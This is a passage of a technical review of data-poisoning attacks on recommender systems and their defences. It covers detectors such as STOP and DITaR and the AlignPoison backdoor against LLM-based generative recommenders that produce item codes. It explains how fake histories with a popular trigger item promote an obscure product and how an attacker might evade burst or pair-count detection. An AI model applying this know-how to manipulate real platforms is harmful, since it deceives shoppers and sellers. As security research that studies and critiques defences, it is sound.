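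LoRec also worked with two other recommenders, GRU4Rec and FMLP-Rec. On the Arts dataset, it reduced the bandwagon attack's hit rate on GRU4Rec from 7.0% to 0.36%, although the 7.0% figure has a reported spread of 5.9 points. FMLP-Rec, which uses filters and simple layers instead of attention, was harder to poison even without a defence.

But none of the attacks was designed for sequences. Random and bandwagon fake users click on a target and some other items. The detector was trained on bandwagon examples. DP comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) and works on a table of users and ratings. It gives the target the top rating, trains a model on the result, and fills the rest of the profile mainly with items the model predicts the fake user would rate highly. Rev uses gradients to solve the two-level problem, but it ran out of memory on Arts and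 MIND. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they turned rating profiles into ordered histories.

The attacks were also weak. Fifty random articles from MIND would include a given target for about 0.08% of readers, and the DP attack got its target into the top fifty for 0.099%. With the same 1% budget, DDSP put its target in the top ten for over 4% of Beauty users. The datasets differ, and LoRec might well stop DDSP too, but these results aren't much evidence that it would.

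### STOP and very small attacks

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents STOP, a detector designed for attacks that use few accounts and imitate real users. STOP first builds a graph that links two users if they have rated at least ten of the same items. It then discards users who seem unconnected to any attack and removes links that probably arose by chance. It also divides the ratings into five slices by order, to separate lasting similarities between users from brief ones.

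STOP then represents each user as a point and draws two spheres around a common centre. With d as the user's distance from the centre, the anomaly score is

$$s = (d - r_{\max})(d - r_{\min})$$

Users between the spheres have a negative score and count as normal. If the radii are 1 and 3, a user at distance 2 from the centre scores −1. Users at distances 0.5 and 4 score 1.25 and 3, so STOP flags both. The inner sphere is sensible because fake users made to resemble the average too closely could be suspiciously near the centre.

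Feng and colleagues tested the detector STOP against seven types of attack, using film ratings from MovieLens and FilmTrust and ratings from Douban, a Chinese review site. In most cases it caught every fake user and flagged almost no real ones. Even a low false alarm rate matters when fakes are rare. In one MovieLens test with about 20 fake users, the competing detector CNN-BAG caught 97.5% of them but also flagged 2.7% of the real users, or about 160 people. STOP caught all the fake users, with a false alarm rate that rounds to zero.

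STOP can fail when there are too few fake users to form a pattern. On Douban, it missed all three fake users in four of the attacks and all six in one. Feng and colleagues argue that attacks this small do little damage, but they judge damage by the recommender's accuracy, which a seller doesn't need to harm to promote a product. *IndirectAD* promoted its target with half the fake-user ratio of the smallest Douban attack.

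STOP would also probably need changes to work on short sequences. The average Beauty customer has about nine purchases, too few to share ten items with anyone. Feng and colleagues tested the attacks on matrix factorisation and a graph recommender, not on a sequential model. According to the published abstract, STOP separates "sequence-varying and sequence-stable components", but the fake ratings in the experiments have no timestamps, so it's unclear which slice each one belongs to.

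### Repairing a model after fake orders

Removing fake accounts doesn't help when the fake purchases are mixed into real customers' histories. Deleting those customers would also discard their genuine purchases. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DITaR in *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders*. It is meant to find the individual purchases that did harm and reverse their effect.

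Qin and colleagues simulated three kinds of *fake order*. One repeats an item several times in a row, as a click farm might, another replaces an item with an unrelated one, and the third swaps two items that aren't next to each other. In the main setting, 30% of users had fake orders in their histories. These made up 14.03% of all interactions on MovieLens-1M and 11.89% on Beauty. The paper gives 13.18% for Yelp, but its count of 43,165 is 1.3% of the 3,277,932 interactions, so the count is probably missing a digit.

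DITaR checks each purchase with two models. A *collaborative* model mainly learns which items tend to follow one another in customers' histories, while a *semantic* model uses Llama 2's representations of the items' descriptions. A genuine purchase should be consistent with both. If someone buys shampoo, conditioner, a phone cable and hair oil, the cable may fit neither the usual order of purchases nor the descriptions of the other products.

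The detector combines four signals:

- how much the two models' representations disagree
- how much their predictions disagree
- how unusual the item's popularity is
- how badly the item fits the surrounding sequence

It smooths the scores along the history and flags purchases that score above a threshold. Qin and colleagues say their contrastive loss keeps the two models independent, but the published formula rewards agreement between them. Agreement on normal purchases would make disagreement a better warning sign.

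DITaR tunes its threshold for detection performance on a validation set, which seems to require a platform to have already identified some fake purchases.

### Why keep a fake order?

DITaR doesn't reverse every purchase it flags. For each flagged purchase i, it estimates

$$\text{Inf}(i) = -\,g_v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(i;\theta)$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of the loss on clean validation data. This is LOKI's formula with the validation loss in place of the target's score, so a positive value means that the purchase increases the loss on clean data. DITaR treats purchases with positive values as harmful and leaves the others alone.

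Qin and colleagues found that unrelated items consistently reduced accuracy on MovieLens, while swapping items slightly improved it. They suggest that swaps work like the altered copies in contrastive training and keep the model from relying too much on exact order. A platform that only wants accurate recommendations can reasonably keep the swapped purchases.

This rule works poorly against promotion, though. A fake purchase that gets the target recommended to thousands of people without reducing accuracy would get a value of zero or below, so DITaR would keep it. Attackers who try to preserve accuracy already aim for such purchases. The platform could instead measure each purchase's influence on a suspicious product's score, if it had some idea which product to check.

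For the harmful purchases, DITaR runs training in reverse and moves the weights to raise the loss:

$$\theta_m = \theta_t + \eta_1 \sum_{i \in \text{harmful}} \nabla_\theta L(i;\theta_t)$$

This can ruin the model if it continues for too long, because the loss has no upper limit. DITaR therefore follows each such step with a smaller, ordinary training step on clean data and monitors accuracy on the validation set. Qin and colleagues don't say where a platform with a contaminated log would get the clean data.

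### How well did the repair work?

The table shows HR@10 for users' real next items. "Clean" means trained on the original data, and "retrained" means trained from scratch after deleting the fake orders.

| Dataset | Recommender | Clean | Retrained | DITaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.4329 | 0.4311 | 0.4386 |
| MovieLens-1M | GRU4Rec | 0.4288 | 0.4207 | 0.4369 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.5111 | 0.4975 | 0.5036 |
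| Beauty | SASRec | 0.3356 | 0.3320 | 0.3364 |
| Beauty | GRU4Rec | 0.3159 | 0.3087 | 0.3070 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.3601 | 0.3462 | 0.3523 |
| Yelp | SASRec | 0.5155 | 0.4932 | 0.5003 |
| Yelp | GRU4Rec | 0.5187 | 0.4547 | 0.5072 |
| Yelp | BERT4Rec | 0.6453 | 0.6225 | 0.6309 |

DITaR beat retraining in eight of nine cases and beat the clean model in three. Each result is an average of only two runs, and some of the differences are small.

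The comparison leaves out the most important number, the poisoned model's accuracy before the repair. Without it, readers can't tell how much damage DITaR undid. If the fake orders had lowered HR@10 by only 0.003, a repaired score close to the clean model's wouldn't be impressive.

DITaR's components seem to matter. For SASRec on Beauty, HR@10 was 0.3240 without the influence function, 0.3108 without the semantic model and 0.3061 without the collaborative one. All three results are worse than simply deleting the fake orders and retraining, so a poorly targeted repair can hurt accuracy more than it helps.

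DITaR repaired the model in five epochs (passes over the training data), compared with 100 to 180 for retraining. That count excludes training the two detection models and computing the influence of every flagged purchase, and Qin and colleagues don't report the total time.

DITaR seems best suited to attacks such as CREAT and INFAttack, which change real customers' training histories. But the experiments don't include either attack, and the simulated fake orders don't promote a target product. The results show that DITaR can preserve accuracy, but not that it would remove a promoted product from recommendations.

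### When do the fake clicks arrive?

In experiments on datasets, researchers usually add all the fake histories at once and then retrain the model. Most attacks choose the items and sometimes their order, but not the times of the clicks. Zhao and colleagues, for example, define a history as an ordered list without timestamps. A real platform records when each click happens, so an attacker there also has to choose the times. The 2017 attack on YouTube had to do this because it ran on the live site, for three weeks.

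The timing of ratings can help defenders detect fake ones. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) assumes that attackers inject many ratings for a target item within a short period. Its detector divides each item's rating history into time windows and uses a statistical test to find windows that differ from the rest.

Spreading out the purchases helps less when the target is obscure. If 224 fake users each buy the target once over 30 days, it gains about seven sales a day, but the average product in the version of Beauty used to test DDSP has only 16 purchases in the entire dataset.

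A detector can also examine the rhythm of each user's actions. In *Phase-Dynamic Model of User Interactions for Protecting Recommender Systems from Poisoning Attacks*, Semenov, Mikhav and colleagues (2026) turn short stretches of activity into time signals and describe each with 15 numbers, including measures of how often patterns recur and how regular they are. When set to flag 1% of real users, their method caught 29% of the fakes, compared with 3% for ordinary statistics.

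That's a large improvement, but not enough to ban users automatically. With 22,363 real users and 224 fake ones, it would flag about 224 real users and only 65 of the fake ones. Semenov and colleagues recommend it as an additional risk score, not as a complete defence.

Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no poisoning attack on sequential recommenders in which the attacker chooses the timestamps or the date of injection, though such work may exist under other names. Nobody seems to have measured how much promotion an attacker loses by injecting fake sequences slowly enough to escape a detector that looks for bursts.

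### Sessions without accounts

A site has no account to ban and no long history to examine when a visitor is anonymous. GRU4Rec and NARM were designed for anonymous sessions, but the attack and defence papers above mostly test them on identified users' histories.

The usual budget also becomes meaningless, since one person can produce any number of sessions. One percent of the shop sessions that Hidasi and colleagues used in 2015 would be about 80,000. If each took as long as a fake co-visit in the 2017 YouTube attack, one server would need about 17 days to produce them.

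A site can still check IP addresses. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) mentions this as a way to find fake accounts, but adds that attackers can avoid it by registering only a few accounts on each compromised machine. Attackers could spread fake sessions across machines in the same way, though 80,000 sessions would require many more machines than a few hundred accounts. Blocking an address may also block many real customers who share it through an office or mobile network.

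Most of the other evidence becomes weaker. A session of four clicks has only three steps, so one unlikely step means little, and STOP could not link two sessions that short by ten shared items. A detector would probably have to look for the same pair of items across many sessions. The site could then exclude those sessions from training without identifying the person behind them.

A site could also give all anonymous sessions less weight than those of registered customers, as eBay did with visits in 2017. This would limit an attack without detecting it, but the recommender would learn less from new customers, whom session-based recommenders mainly serve. A smaller search, also in October 2026, found no study of poisoning through anonymous sessions, and so no measurements of how many fake sessions an attack needs or how well any of these defences would work.

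## Poisoning recommenders that generate item codes, 2026

Nearly all the recommenders described so far score every item in the catalogue and show the highest-scoring ones. A *generative recommender* instead generates a short code for the next item, piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese video company Kuaishou deployed one called OneRec in two feeds with 400 million daily users and measured its effect on 5% of the traffic.

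In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, Notre Dame and Meta published AlignPoison, an attack on recommenders that generate item codes. Each fake user clicks one or two ordinary items, then a very popular item called the *trigger*, then the target, which is the item the attacker wants recommended. After retraining, the model should recommend the target to people who have just clicked the trigger, without changing what it recommends to others.

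Most of AlignPoison's method deals with choosing the ordinary items, but the results suggest that the trigger usually matters more. This makes the attack very similar to the fake co-visits of 2017, except that the order of the two items is now fixed.

### From a product description to a code

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIGER, a generative recommender that gives each item a *semantic ID*, a short code computed from the item's description.

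A language model first turns the item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and a small network compresses that vector. TIGER then uses three *codebooks*, each a numbered list of 256 reference vectors. At each level $l$, it picks the reference vector nearest to what remains of the item's vector, writes down its number, and subtracts it:

$$c_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_l - e_k^{(l)} \rVert, \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l - e_{c_l}^{(l)}$$

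Suppose an item has the vector (0.9, 0.4). If the nearest reference vector in the first codebook is number 7, (1, 0), subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.4). If the nearest vector to that remainder in the second codebook is number 1, (0, 0.5), subtracting it leaves (−0.1, −0.1). If number 4 in the third codebook is nearest to this new remainder, the item's code is (7, 1, 4).

The first number represents the broad kind of product and the later ones add detail, so similar items tend to have codes that start with the same numbers. When two items share all three numbers, TIGER adds a fourth to tell them apart.

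### Writing a code instead of scoring a catalogue

Unlike SASRec, TIGER doesn't compare the user's vector with a vector for every item. It reads the user's history as a string of codes, assigns a probability to each possible first number of the next item's code, then to each second number given the first, and so on. The probability of item t after history H is the product

$$p(t \mid H) = \prod_{l} p(c_l \mid H, c_1, \dots, c_{l-1})$$

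Computing this for every item would take too long, so generative recommenders use beam search, which keeps only the most probable unfinished codes at each step. This can lose good items early. Suppose codes have two numbers and the search keeps two candidates:

| First number | Probability | Best complete codes | Kept after the first step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.15 | yes |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | yes |
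| 7 | 0.2 | 0.18 | no |

The item with probability 0.18 should come second, but the search drops it because few other likely items have codes that start with 7. The list therefore contains the items with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15.

Losses of this kind seem to be common. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang and Li, 2026) started with held-out items that were plausible recommendations before TIGER narrowed them down by code. Only 29.9% remained after the last semantic number.

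An attacker therefore has to raise the probability of the target's first number enough for it to be kept, then do the same for the other numbers. A training example with the target as its label raises all of these probabilities. It also slightly helps other items that share the target's first number. With 3,686 items spread evenly over 256 first numbers, about 14 items share each one. Real purchases of those items can in turn help the target pass the first step.

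A platform can use semantic IDs without generating them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) describes systems at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that feed the codes into models that score items. AlignPoison has been tested only on models that generate the codes.

### A popular item as the trigger

One of the attacks paired a digital caliper, a popular measuring tool, with an obscure metal hose clamp. In an example from the paper, a shopper had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and then the caliper. The clamp wasn't among the clean model's 50 recommendations, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

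The attack in *IndirectAD* first has to make its trigger item more prominent. AlignPoison instead picks a trigger that is already popular, so many real customers will click it anyway.

The attacker has black-box access to the recommender and can see the catalogue. They don't know the item codes or real users' histories, and they can't edit product descriptions. They can find a trigger from best-seller lists alone.

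### Two scores for a prefix

In AlignPoison, the *prefix* is the items before the trigger. The method builds candidate prefixes of at most two items from the recommender's lists and scores each on two criteria.

The first score comes from the trigger's rank r in the clean model's list after prefix Q. A high rank suggests that real customers often go from the items in Q to the trigger. If the trigger isn't in the list, AlignPoison discards the prefix.

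The second score estimates how popular the prefix is. AlignPoison queries the recommender with single items from the catalogue and counts how often each item i appears in the lists that come back. With $c(i)$ for that count, n for the number of different items observed and ε for a small constant, the item's exposure is

$$\text{pop}(i) = \frac{c(i) + \epsilon}{\sum_j c(j) + \epsilon n}$$

The exposure of a prefix is the geometric mean over its items, so two items with exposures of 0.02 and 0.005 give 0.01. AlignPoison then multiplies the scores:

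$$U(Q) = \phi(r(Q))^{w_r} \cdot \text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

Here φ decreases as the trigger's rank gets worse, and the weights $w_r$ and $w_p$ set how much each score counts. Because the scores are multiplied, a prefix gets a low utility if it is rare or if it rarely leads to the trigger.

AlignPoison makes every step in a fake sequence plausible except the last, from the trigger to the target. This reverses an idea from the 2021 alternating attack of Yue and colleagues, which surrounded the target with items unlikely to lead to it.

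The theory behind the formula leaves something out, though. Zhang and colleagues start from the goal of maximising

$$\sum_Q \mu(Q)\,A_Q(n_Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is how often a real history ends in Q followed by the trigger, and $A_Q(n_Q)$ is how often the attack succeeds there after $n_Q$ fake histories. Both scores are estimates of parts of μ. Neither measures A, although a very common context might be harder to poison because the model has already learned from many real customers what comes next.

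### Dividing up the fake histories

AlignPoison could give all its fake histories to the prefix with the highest utility, but they would be nearly identical. It instead chooses the probability $\pi(Q)$ of using each prefix by maximising

$$\sum_Q \pi(Q)\,U(Q) - \alpha \sum_Q \pi(Q) \log \pi(Q)$$

The second part is the entropy of the distribution, multiplied by a temperature α, and it rewards spreading the histories out. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

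$$\pi(Q) = \frac{e^{U(Q)/\alpha}}{\sum_{Q'} e^{U(Q')/\alpha}}$$

Suppose two prefixes have utilities 0.8 and 0.4, and α is 0.5. Then $e^{1.6}$ is 4.95 and $e^{0.8}$ is 2.23, so the first prefix gets 4.95/7.18, or 69%. Out of 100 fake histories, 69 would use the first prefix and 31 the second. With α = 0.1 the split would be 98 to 2, and with α = 1 it would be 60 to 40. On the Office dataset described below, α = 0.5 worked best.

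The utilities in this example are probably much larger than the formula alone would produce. Exposures sum to one over the whole catalogue, so most are tiny. If φ is 1/r and both weights are 1, a prefix with an exposure of 0.01 has a utility of 0.01 when the trigger ranks first and 0.0025 when it ranks fourth. At α = 0.5, two such prefixes would split every 100 histories almost evenly, 50.4 to 49.6. The temperature made a clear difference in the experiments, so the implementation presumably rescales the utilities, but the paper gives no rescaling step.

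### How well did it work?

Zhang and colleagues attacked a recommender modelled on OneRec and *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework that gives each item a code of three numbers. The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B generates the codes. The datasets were Amazon reviews of industrial and scientific products ("Industrial") and of office products ("Office"), and MicroLens, a collection of short videos whose codes come from images and sound as well as text.

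The targets came from the least popular 20% of items, and each had its own trigger from the 20 most popular items. For the test, Zhang and colleagues took real histories that contained a trigger and cut them off right after it. The *lift* is the target's hit rate on these histories with the poisoned model minus its hit rate with the clean one.

In the baselines, the prefix consists of random items, popular items, items that often occur with the target, or items chosen by a method adapted from DDSP. All of them end with the trigger and the target, except for one set of random histories that leaves out the trigger. The table gives the lift for the top ten in percentage points:

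| Dataset and poison ratio | Random, no trigger | Random | Popular | Co-occurring | DDSP | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
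| MicroLens, 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison had the highest lift in every row. On Industrial at 0.5%, it reached 36.7 points, compared with 22.7 for the best baseline. The target also tended to appear near the top, with a lift of 42.9 points for the top three on Industrial at 1%. With a different language model, Llama-3.2-1B, AlignPoison still beat random prefixes on MicroLens, by 18.7 points to 13.6.

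### How much does the prefix add?

On Industrial at 1%, adding the trigger to random histories raised the lift from 0.1 to 43.3 points. Choosing the prefix carefully added another 9.1. On Office at 1%, the trigger added 33.5 points and the chosen prefix only 0.4. In the same setting, random prefixes did slightly better than AlignPoison for the top three and top five.

The prefix matters more when the budget is smaller. Averaged over the three datasets, the trigger added 15.3 points and the chosen prefix 11.7 at a 0.5% budget. At 1%, the trigger added 28.4 points and the prefix 7.6. On MicroLens, however, the prefix added more than the trigger at both budgets.

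Fake sequences of random items, a best-seller and the target produced most of the effect on the two Amazon datasets, so an attacker who can create more fake accounts may not need to query the recommender. Random prefixes may work well because they vary so much. Only the trigger reliably comes before the target, so the model has little else to associate with the target.

The trigger's large effect is partly due to the test design, because every test history ends with the trigger and fake histories without it don't train the model on what to recommend after it. A more informative control would put the trigger earlier in the fake history, or leave out the prefix and use only the trigger and the target. On MicroLens at 0.5%, Zhang and colleagues tried chosen prefixes of one, two and three items, which gave lifts of 17.5, 23.2 and 23.6 points, but they did not try leaving out the prefix.

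The two scores also seem to work only in combination. On Office at 0.5%, the lift for the top three was 16.6 points with both scores, 11.2 with the trigger's rank alone and 4.8 with popularity alone. Random prefixes gave a lift of 10.0 points, so choosing prefixes by popularity alone was worse than choosing them at random.

When the attacker does query the recommender, the search may need few queries. A search limited to 100 queries gave a lift of 22.5 points on MicroLens, compared with 23.2 for the full search. By comparison, copying a recommender in 2021 took hundreds of thousands of ranked lists. It isn't clear whether the 100 queries include the first pass through the catalogue, which could itself need one query per item.

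### Some odd baseline numbers

Several figures in the table are hard to explain. Doubling the poison lowered the lift of popular prefixes on Office from 11.5 to 5.0 points and slightly lowered the lift of random prefixes on MicroLens. On Industrial at 1%, popular and co-occurring prefixes have identical results at all five list lengths that Zhang and colleagues report. The DDSP results on Industrial are exactly 0.6 points above the random ones in seven of ten comparisons.

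The adapted DDSP doesn't represent the original well either. Zhang and colleagues describe it as mapping optimised perturbation vectors to the nearest items, whereas the original DDSP builds its histories by beam search through a surrogate model's recommendations.

The test sets may also have been small. All the results for popular and co-occurring prefixes on Industrial are multiples of 1/75 after rounding, which suggests about 75 test histories. AlignPoison's 14-point lead over the best baseline at 0.5% would then be about ten histories, or roughly two standard errors. AlignPoison's results don't fit this pattern, perhaps because they are averages over several runs. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

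None of this casts much doubt on the trigger's effect, which is large on both Amazon datasets. The smaller differences between prefixes are much less certain.

### Why does a planted pair work?

The language model inside the recommender may be part of the reason. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, measured how often a model's top five recommendations were items that had directly followed one of the user's items in the training data. Recommenders built on a language model repeated these pairs more often than TIGER, which isn't built on one. The difference remained when they made TIGER almost as large. AlignPoison depends on this kind of repetition, such as recommending a clamp after a caliper.

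The training procedure may then strengthen this association. Kong and colleagues describe how the recommender first learns to predict the next code and then goes through reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of 1 for generating the code of the item the user actually chose. In a fake history, that item is the target, so if the fake histories are also in the data for this stage, the model is rewarded for recommending the clamp after the caliper. It can receive this reward only if it already generates the clamp's code sometimes, so the first stage must make that code at least somewhat likely.

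Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same attack on SASRec or any other scoring model, so their experiments can't show that recommenders are easier to poison when they generate item codes. They only imply it, by describing the vulnerability as dependent on decoding.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, compared TIGER and SASRec on test cases where the last step repeated a pair of neighbouring items from the training data. SASRec's NDCG@10 was 0.379 on Beauty and TIGER's was 0.246. TIGER did better on Office, with 0.272 to 0.241, and the two were close on industrial and scientific products. Ding and colleagues attribute TIGER's weakness to its shared codes, because part of what it learns about one item spreads to others whose codes start with the same numbers. SASRec might therefore learn a planted pair as easily as TIGER does, or more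 easily.

### Is the promotion limited to the trigger?

Shared codes could also make the attack less precise. Other measuring tools may have codes that start like the caliper's, so people who clicked one of those might see the clamp too. Zhang and colleagues built a second set of test histories, without the trigger, to measure the target's exposure, but they report no results for it. They acknowledge that the lift alone doesn't prove that the attack promotes the target only for histories with the trigger.

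They report accuracy on histories that don't end with a trigger. HR@10 for the real next item went from 0.08 to 0.10 on Industrial at 0.5%, from 0.13 to 0.15 on Office, and from 0.06 to 0.04 on MicroLens. They call the last change minor, though it is a third of the clean model's score. Poison shouldn't make a recommender more accurate, so the rises suggest that differences of 0.02 may be noise. In any case, the target could appear in many people's lists without changing HR@10 much.

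### The detection tests

Zhang and colleagues first tried Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a detection method from 2015. It links users to the items in their histories and spreads suspicion along those links from a few starting users. It caught at most 1.2% of the fake users when set to flag 1% of real users.

The result is weak evidence of stealth. The detector started from five users whom Zhang and colleagues picked by activity, number of items and item rarity. If none of the five was fake, the detector had a poor starting point. A fake user with four clicks, mostly on ordinary or popular items, is unlikely to stand out by these criteria.

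The second detector measured how far the recommender's internal representation of each history lay from those of clean histories. Zhang and colleagues report its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake history as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 for the bandwagon attack. For AlignPoison it was lower but still above chance, at 0.67 on Office, 0.64 on Industrial and 0.71 on MicroLens.

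But the detector's input included only the prefix and the trigger. It omitted the target, and therefore the only step that makes the history strange. AlignPoison selects the prefix and trigger to look natural, so the test was easy to pass.

### How many fake users were there?

A platform could instead count how often each pair of neighbouring items appears. Whether this works depends on how many fake histories share each pair.

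There were at most 20 pairs, since each target had its own trigger from the 20 most popular items. The total number of fake histories is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues define the ratio as the share of histories that are fake but give the size of the Industrial training set as 36,619 interactions. They also mention 7,694 users, apparently for the same dataset.

| Basis of the 0.5% ratio | Fake histories | Per pair |
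|---|---|---|
| 36,619 training interactions | about 184 | about 9 |
| 7,694 users | about 39 | about 2 |

The detection results suggest that the larger number of fake users is correct. With only 39, catching one would give a detection rate of 2.6%, but the reported rates on Industrial at 0.5% are 0.6% and 1.2%. Unless these rates are averages, a rate of 0.6% requires at least 154 fake users.

On this reading, the attack used a larger budget than its ratio implies. If each fake history belongs to a separate account, 184 accounts are 2.4% of the 7,694 users, more than twice the 1% fake-user ratio in the DDSP experiments.

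A seller with one product might need far fewer fake accounts, however. If the pairs don't affect each other, about nine accounts would produce the average lift of 36.7 points after one trigger. Industrial's most popular trigger appears over 2,300 times in the training data. If it is also the latest click for about 6% of users, the target would newly enter the top ten for around 2.3% of all users, or 177 people. That is about 20 per fake account, compared with roughly four for DDSP on Beauty. The estimate depends on several assumptions, and most triggers are less popular, but it shows why a small attack of this kind deserves attention.

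### Would counting pairs catch them?

Nine copies of one pair should be easy to notice in data like these. Ding and colleagues found that in newer versions of the two Amazon categories, only 4.0% of test cases for industrial and scientific products and 4.4% for office products repeated a pair of neighbouring items from the training data.

An obscure target makes the repetition stand out more. Suppose it has five real purchases. If people bought things independently of each other, the most popular trigger would come directly before the target about 0.3 times:

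$$\frac{2{,}300 \times 5}{36{,}619} \approx 0.31$$

The attack adds nine purchases of the target straight after the same item, which would make up nine of the target's 14 purchases. A platform could list every obscure product for which more than half of the purchases, and perhaps at least five, come straight after one item.

Such a list would also contain real combinations, like a printer and its ink cartridge, so someone would have to check whether each pair makes sense. The method would produce more false alarms on a site like Steam, where 37.4% of the test cases in the same study repeated a known pair. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a pair count. Nine copies could also be harder to spot on a platform with billions of clicks.

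An attacker could respond by giving each target many triggers, so that no pair occurs often, but this might weaken the attack because the model would train on fewer examples of each pair. Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse, with several targets for one trigger, and the lift on MicroLens fell from 23.2 to 20.1 points. This result doesn't show what happens when one target has several triggers.

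The attacker could also put another item between the trigger and the target. Ding and colleagues found that both TIGER and SASRec become less accurate as the relevant items get further apart, so this would probably reduce the lift too.

### Other attacks on these recommenders

Ten preprint searches and one general web search found no other 2026 attack on semantic-ID recommenders that works only by adding interaction histories. The evidence for this kind of attack therefore comes from one paper, which no other group seems to have replicated yet.

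Related attacks usually also change the platform's data about the item. PUDA, from *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, rewrites the target's title to imitate those of frequently recommended items. *VENOMREC* poisons several kinds of data together, because a recommender that combines them can often resist an attack on just one. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks triggered by text in an item's description rather than by a click in the user's history.

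Merchants normally maintain their own titles and descriptions (*GuardAgent*, 2026), so editing text is often easier than running fake accounts. On a platform that uses semantic IDs, a new description could also give the item a new code. Wang and Li found that alternative descriptions of the same item changed 38.4% of the exact codes, though text search still ranked the right item first in 99.57% of cases. A seller might be able to reword a description until the first numbers of the product's code match a bestseller's, then use fewer fake users to link the two items. AlignPoison keeps descriptions and codes fixed, so its experiments don't cover rewording combined with fake users.
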